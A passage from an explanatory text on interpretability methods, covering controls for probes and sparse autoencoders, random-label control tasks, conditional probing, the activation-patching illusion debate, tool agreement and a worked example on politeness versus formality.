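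Another possible test is to retrain the dictionary from a different random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found high label scores on a random GPT-2, but the SAE's entries did not reappear after retraining. Many entries fail this test on trained models as well. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on the same model from different starting values and could match only 1.1 to 3.9 per cent of entries between them at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The paper attributes this to large dictionaries allowing many equally good ways to divide the same activations.

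An entry's failure to reappear in another dictionary is therefore weak evidence that it describes nothing. Two dictionaries could divide a continuous region with many dimensions in different places and reconstruct it equally well, in which case the individual entries would be arbitrary even though the region would be real.

### Dictionaries with random entries

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised the dictionary. First they built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They made one version in which all features were equally common and another in which some were much rarer than others. They counted a feature as found if its cosine similarity with any dictionary entry was above 0.8.

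An SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the right directions. When all features were equally common, three SAE designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 features; BatchTopK, for example, found 3. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 per cent. When frequencies varied, all four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK found 43 per cent of the features and the others found 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones.

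Interference was severe in this test. By the earlier formula, its standard deviation is about 0.45 with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, while even 160 active features in Gemma-2-2B would give 0.26. The failure rates may therefore not carry over to real models, although TopK's success in the simpler version shows that the task was possible.

For real activations, they trained three restricted SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The frozen decoder kept random dictionary entries and learned only when to activate them. The frozen encoder kept random activation patterns apart from a learned threshold, and learned the entries. The soft-frozen decoder let each entry move, but only as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. The table shows results for BatchTopK at layer 12:

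| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of a concept probe using one entry | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The causal editing score measures whether changing dictionary entries can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others. Label scores averaged 0.88 for the soft-frozen version and 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, and that standard tests can't show that a dictionary is meaningful.

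In the paper's own statistical tests across models and layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on the concept probe and 20 of 30 on causal editing, so "match" is too strong. The high probe scores still call for caution, because with 73,728 entries to choose from, one will often correlate with a concept by chance.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. If an entry starts at d₀ and the feature f is orthogonal to it, the entry can move to 0.8d₀ + 0.6f. This stays within the limit and gives the entry a cosine of 0.6 with f, whereas the cosine between random directions in 2,304 dimensions has a standard deviation of only 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an entry is extremely unlikely to come within a cosine of 0.8 of an arbitrary feature, but 0.6 may be enough to do well on these tests.

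Freezing the decoder completely doesn't remove all learning either, because the encoder still learns when each entry is active, which is what a label describes. Freezing the encoder is therefore the stricter control for labels, and only about 30 per cent of entries scored above 0.7 under it.

A label can also be tested by writing text to fit it and checking whether the feature activates. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial documents, a language model named each feature and then wrote new passages to fit the name. The study compared SAE entries with the activation's own coordinates and with random directions. One accuracy measure barely separated the three, because coordinates and random directions are active on almost any text. But on passages written for a different feature's name, the coordinates and random directions still scored between 36 and 66 per cent, while the SAE entries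 scored between 2 and 4 per cent.

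## Controls that separate the tool's categories from the model's

Random word groups formed the same shapes as animal words, and dictionaries trained on random networks received good labels. In both cases, researchers applied a tool to material that could not contain what the tool seemed to find. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a similar check for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, keeping the language model and the texts but replacing the labels with random ones.

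### Random labels that a probe has to memorise

Hewitt and Liang's main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe takes the activation for a word and predicts one of 45 tags, such as "adjective" or "plural noun". For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as a verb in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

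Each word has to keep the same random tag in every sentence, so that a probe that memorises well also scores well on new sentences. If "dog" had a new random tag in every sentence, no probe could predict the tags in new sentences, and every probe would look equally selective.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The table gives accuracies in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
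|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units made the probe much worse at memorising arbitrary tags but hardly affected its accuracy on the real ones.

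Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 per cent compared with 97.2) but more selective (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, and that the probe uses a word's identity to guess its tag.

This control relies on the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives reason to doubt this. Its prompting-based probing method scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, although the paper's other tests had suggested that the method was highly selective. The random tags depend on the word, and activations contain a lot of information about the word, so a high control score can reflect how easily a probe can identify words from the activations, as well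 as how much it can memorise.

### How many activations a linear probe can fit

Linear probes memorise too, and a short calculation shows how much. In d dimensions, a linear probe has d weights and one constant, which makes d + 1 adjustable numbers. Take d + 1 activations in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. For any choice of labels yᵢ, each +1 or −1, the probe fits them perfectly if

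w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ for every activation hᵢ

Fitting a linear probe with a bias term to d + 1 points in d dimensions means solving d + 1 linear equations with d + 1 unknowns. These equations have a solution if the points are in general position, so the probe can separate up to d + 1 such points under any labelling.

In a plane, a straight line can separate three points however a researcher labels them, unless the points lie on one line. With four points at the corners of a square, a line can produce 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The other two require separating one diagonal pair from the other, which is the same obstacle as with disc colour in Othello. In d dimensions, a linear probe can fit every labelling of d + 1 points and half the labellings of 2(d + 1) points. If activations have 4,096 dimensions, that means every labelling of 4,097 points and half the labellings of 8,194.

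A perfect score on a small training set is therefore no evidence of a category in the model. Testing on new examples helps only if they differ enough from the old ones. Suppose a dataset contains 500 different words, and the activations for each word stay similar from one sentence to the next. A probe that has learned an arbitrary label for each word will also do well on new sentences containing those words. The control task measures this kind of success, and keeping the test words out of the training set prevents it.

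Researchers can adapt the random labels to test for a shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would have the intended effect when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average AUC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have detected something besides position.

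### Crediting the activation with what it adds

Shuffling labels within a position holds the context fixed, as the separate probes for odd and even Othello moves did. The alternative is to supply the context to the probe. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on baseline information B, such as the input vector for a word, and another on B together with the activation R. The activation's contribution to predicting the label Y is

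H(Y|B) − H(Y|B,R)

H is the uncertainty that remains about the label, in bits. To calculate it, a researcher takes the best probe of a chosen type and averages −log₂ q over the examples, where q is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. A probe that is always certain and right leaves 0 bits, and one that always gives each of two possible labels a probability of 1/2 leaves 1 bit.

Suppose that half the answers in a dataset are lies, and that the instruction in the prompt ("lie" or "be honest") matches the label 95 per cent of the time. Each probe below gives its preferred label a probability equal to its accuracy a, so the remaining uncertainty is −a·log₂ a − (1 − a)·log₂(1 − a):

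| Information available to the probe | Accuracy | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.000 bit |
| Instruction | 95% | 0.286 bits |
| Instruction and activation | 96% | 0.242 bits |

Nearly all of the lie detector's 96 per cent accuracy is available from the prompt. The activation adds only 0.286 − 0.242 = 0.044 bits.

Many studies subtract the baseline's score from the activation's score. This can understate what an activation adds when it contains only information the baseline lacks. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe given only the word does well. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a representation that encodes the part of speech only for ambiguous words. It would score below the baseline by itself, but the two together would score higher than either alone. In ELMo, subtracting scores gave 0.20 bits of information about part of speech for the first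 layer and 0.16 for the second. The conditional measure gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent loss between the layers was information that the input vectors already supplied.

Giving a probe the context as an extra input doesn't always have the same effect as holding the context constant. In Othello, a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables: whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to that player. A linear probe can only add its inputs, so including whose turn it is would not help it read disc colour. Training separate probes for odd and even moves does help, because it holds the turn constant for each probe.

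The result also depends on the choice of baseline. If B were the whole text and the probe could compute anything, the activation would always add zero, because the model computes the activation from the text. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to encryption, since an encrypted document contains the same information as the original but is much harder to use. A positive result means that a probe of this type can read the label more easily when it has the activation. A result near zero means that the probe's success isn't evidence of anything beyond the baseline, as with the decoders that did no better than a model reading the text. Even then, the model being probed could still be using the information.

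### Comparing an edit with other edits

Causal interventions test whether a model uses the information a tool finds in it, but they also need controls, because a large enough change in almost any direction will disturb the model's output. Researchers therefore compare an edit with equally large edits along other directions. Directions for unrelated concepts are a stricter control than random directions, which make the comparison easy to pass because later layers may hardly respond to them.

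Researchers should also measure outputs that the edit is not supposed to change. Suppose a push along a "French" direction makes a model answer in French but also raises its error rate on sums from 5 to 40 per cent. The push has affected more than the choice of language, and researchers who checked only whether the answers were in French would miss this.

Even when the size of an edit is matched, the resulting activation may be one the model would not normally produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that, across many methods, edited activations often fall outside the natural range. These activations can trigger parts of the network that play no role in ordinary runs. The output may change as predicted but for the wrong reason, or the edit may have side effects that appear only in contexts the researcher did not test.

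### The patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a way in which an edit can succeed along a direction the model doesn't use. Their edits copy only one component of an activation. If s is the activation from one run, t the activation from another, and v a direction of length 1, patching along v replaces t with

t + (v·s − v·t)·v

A network that outputs its input unchanged illustrates the problem. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and then computes 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which is x. An input of 1 gives hidden values (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5).

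Patching from the run with input 5 into the run with input 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0), because the difference v·s − v·t is 4/√2. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if v stored the input. But the output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is zero for every input. The patch measures a difference in h₁ and writes part of it into h₂, which never happens in an ordinary run.

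Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and then has John hand someone milk, the model predicts Mary as the recipient. Earlier research had found that it relies on a signal for whether the repeated name, here John, came first or second. Makelov and colleagues trained two directions to reverse this signal when patched, one in the hidden activations of an MLP in layer 8 and one in the residual stream after that layer. The earlier research had found no significant contribution from this MLP.

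The MLP has 3,072 hidden values, which a matrix reduces to 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation therefore cannot affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the MLP direction that lies in these dimensions and patched along what remained. For the residual stream, they removed the part that three attention heads known to read the signal ignore. In the table, 100 per cent means that the patch closed the gap between the two names' scores, and a higher figure means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average:

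| What they patched | Score gap closed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the ignored part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found an even more effective direction, so the search can produce such an effect where the model has learned nothing.

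### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed the search method, object to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Activations normally vary along some directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that describes the model correctly can include an ignored part.

To show that the test can reject a good direction, they apply it to h₃, the unit that carries the input in the small network. They remove the part of this direction that the output ignores, and the patched output rises only from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. But removing that part shortens the vector, and they don't rescale it. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length gives an output of 5. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling,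 because the output depends on only one direction, which is all that remains in both cases. The small network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between the directions artificial in this network, since rotating the axes exchanges their roles.

Wu and colleagues argue that changing 4.2 per cent of GPT-2's answers amounts to finding nothing. They point out that a patch can close half the score gap by moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the gap in this experiment was much larger, averaging about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the correct name. Closing 46.7 per cent of it reduces the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect for a single layer, even if the answer rarely changes.

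Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues made a larger model, GPT2-XL, complete facts incorrectly, for example by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may not work for other facts.

The two groups mostly agree about where GPT-2 stores the signal. In Wu and colleagues' own search, patching the residual stream changed about 70 per cent of answers, while patching the MLP changed 4 per cent. They disagree about how to interpret effects like the one in the MLP. Wu and colleagues would regard it as interesting hidden structure. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP could contain two copies of the signal that cancel out, but find this implausible as a general explanation, because they expect directions with this effect in every MLP between two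 parts of a network that exchange a signal. Under either interpretation, the patch does not show what the MLP contributes in an ordinary run.

Patching the whole activation at the same place is a simple comparison, but its result needs careful interpretation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that the residual-stream direction Makelov and colleagues validated also had a larger effect than the whole activation. A search that rewards large effects can exaggerate a real effect. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) instead chooses parts of the activation that are nearly independent of one another, so exchanging one part is less likely to create an unnatural combination.

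These checks also need testing on cases with a known answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) modifies a real model by adding pathways that have no effect on the test prompts. Because the interventions that activate these pathways are known, the paper can measure how well different methods detect them.

### When agreement between tools counts

Another check is to use a second tool. Suppose a tool returns "deception" in 80 per cent of cases where a model represents deception and in 10 per cent of cases where it doesn't. A positive reading then multiplies the odds that the model represents deception by 0.8/0.1 = 8. If a second tool has the same error rates and its errors are independent, two positive readings multiply the odds by 0.64/0.01 = 64. But if the tools share a weakness, so that both wrongly return "deception" in 8 per cent of cases where the model doesn't represent it, the factor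 is 0.64/0.08 = 8, the same as with one tool.

Tools can share weaknesses for several reasons. The logit lens and the J-lens score the same vocabulary with the same unembedding, so a bias towards long English token vectors would affect both. If a decoder and the model that judges its descriptions come from the same base model, they may make the same guesses about a text. Two probes trained on the same benchmark questions may both learn the layout of those questions. Even tools that look unrelated can perform nearly the same calculation. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) notes that adjusting a profile of neuron responses for the correlations between neurons gives the direction of a common type of probe.

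A tool that returns words is best paired with one that doesn't, such as a comparison of distances or a sparse dictionary. The researcher must also select dictionary entries without relying on words. Searching for entries that a language model has labelled "deception" would reintroduce words through the labels. She can instead select entries by their activity on half of her prompts and test them on the other half.

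Even this pair isn't fully independent, because both tools read the same activations from the same prompts. Most lenses and dictionaries also rely on directions, so both could miss a concept stored in another form.

### Calibrated concept profiles

These controls leave many choices to the researcher, who can make them after seeing the results. Wilam proposes counting a reading as a measurement only if the researcher states which prompts it covers, the unit of its numbers, and the evidence that the numbers come from the model. For comparisons between stages of training, the researcher should also state the smallest change the reading can detect.

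Wilam applied this to Python constructs, such as the "for" loop, in the code model OpenCoder-1.5B. A program generated the prompts, drawing names, nesting, length and nearby code at rates measured in 253,398 Python files. One set contained "for" as a loop. Another contained the same token in other roles, for example in a comment or a variable name. A third set of ordinary code showed how much each neuron normally varies. Each neuron's entry in the profile is

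(mean response to loops − mean response to the token elsewhere) / normal spread

If the means are 3.1 and 2.1 and the normal spread is 0.5, the entry is (3.1 − 2.1) / 0.5 = 2. The spread comes from similar positions in the code because neurons behave differently on, for example, keywords and variable names.

Generating the prompts twice gives two profiles, and the distance between them is the unit of noise. For the typical construct, their cosine similarity was 0.986. Wilam also required the profile to be larger than profiles from shuffled labels or from two halves of the same set. For all 31 constructs tested, the profile was at least six times the 95th percentile of these controls.

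Changing the mixture of surrounding code moved the typical profile by 2.34 units of noise, so a profile describes the model's response to a particular population of prompts. For eight constructs, the prompts with and without the construct also differed in the surrounding code by more than the design allowed. The unit of noise is too small to use for calculating error margins, because the two sets of prompts share the same basic code patterns.

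The profiles could distinguish cases that a probe could not. On the trained model, linear probes separated most constructs from their controls almost perfectly, so their scores were too similar to compare the constructs. Wilam compared the 5 per cent of neurons that responded most to "for" in a loop with the 5 per cent that responded most to "for" in a comprehension, a compact way of building a list. About a quarter of the neurons were in both groups, against 5 per cent expected by chance and 87 per cent for two sets of loop prompts. The model therefore processes the two uses in related but far from identical ways.

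The method can also fail to find a human category. When Wilam grouped constructs by the neurons they share, the groups reflected the division between grammatical elements and built-in names, but not the one between statements and expressions. However, the method can only measure constructs that a researcher has already named, and Wilam tested it on only one model and one programming language.

### Testing a claim about polite and formal requests

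Imagine a researcher who claims that "the model distinguishes polite from formal requests". Her probe separates friendly notes from official letters with 97 per cent accuracy. But a request can be both polite and formal, or neither, and letters also look different from notes. She therefore writes four versions of each request:

| | Formal | Casual |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | I would be grateful if you could send the report. | Could you send me the report? Thanks so much! |
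| Impolite | The report is overdue. Submit it without further excuses. | Send me the report already, I'm sick of waiting. |

The revised claim is that the model represents politeness separately from formality. Before measuring anything, the researcher writes down the tasks, the range of wordings and lengths, the layer, and the smallest difference that will count. She also prepares a second set of polite requests in the same way as the first. If the measured difference between polite and impolite requests is no larger than the difference between the two polite sets, the experiment can't support the claim, though there could still be a difference too small for it to detect. This step assumes that her requests resemble the ones people send.

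She then trains a politeness probe on formal requests only and tests it on casual requests about new tasks. High accuracy supports the claim, because the probe could not have learned to detect formality from requests that were all formal. Accuracy near 50 per cent counts against a single politeness direction, although the model could still represent politeness differently in each style. The test works only if the polite and impolite versions within each style are equally formal.

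A probe trained to detect politeness in requests may have memorised phrases such as "grateful" and "thanks". To test this, a researcher can set a control task in which she gives each phrase a random label and keeps it the same in every request. If the probe scores 92 per cent on politeness and 90 per cent on the random labels, its success is weak evidence that the model represents politeness. A control score of 60 per cent would support that claim much better. The researcher is assuming that phrases are the likely shortcut and that random labels are about as hard to memorise as real ones.

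Next she measures how much the activation adds to a simple description of the prompt: its length, its punctuation and its count of polite words. Suppose this description leaves 0.40 bits of uncertainty about politeness. If adding the activation reduces this to 0.10, the model has made information available that the count of polite words misses, such as the difference between "thanks for your help" and "thanks for nothing". If the uncertainty fell only to 0.38, the probe would no longer support the claim, but this would not show that the model does not use information about politeness. The comparison is valid only if the description includes the obvious shortcuts and she has trained both probes well.

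To test whether the model uses a politeness direction in the residual stream, a researcher can take polite and impolite versions of a request that are equally formal and swap their components along that direction. The claim that the model uses it for politeness gains support if the replies become warmer or cooler but stay equally formal, while swapping the formality component changes the style but not the warmth. The claim loses support if both edits change both qualities, if edits of the same size along unrelated directions work as well, or if the model also gets worse at arithmetic. Any effect that disappears when the researcher swaps the whole activation is suspect.

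These tests assume that the edited activations are close to natural ones and that the distinction shows up in the model's replies. A model trained to be courteous to everyone might recognise rudeness without answering differently. If the edits don't change the replies as expected but the probe transfers between styles, the results still support the claim that politeness can be read from the activations separately from formality, though they don't show that the model uses the distinction.

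Finally, she looks for the distinction with a tool that does not use words. Finding "please" in a J-lens readout would add little, since the word may come straight from the prompt. She uses half of the tasks to select dictionary entries that respond to politeness, without reading their labels, and tests those entries on the other half. Entries that respond to politeness in both styles, alongside others that respond to formality, would support the claim. If she doesn't find them, that would be weak evidence against it, because the dictionary may have separate entries for thanks, apologies and indirect questions instead. The test assumes that the dictionary's training text contained enough requests of all four kinds to learn the difference.
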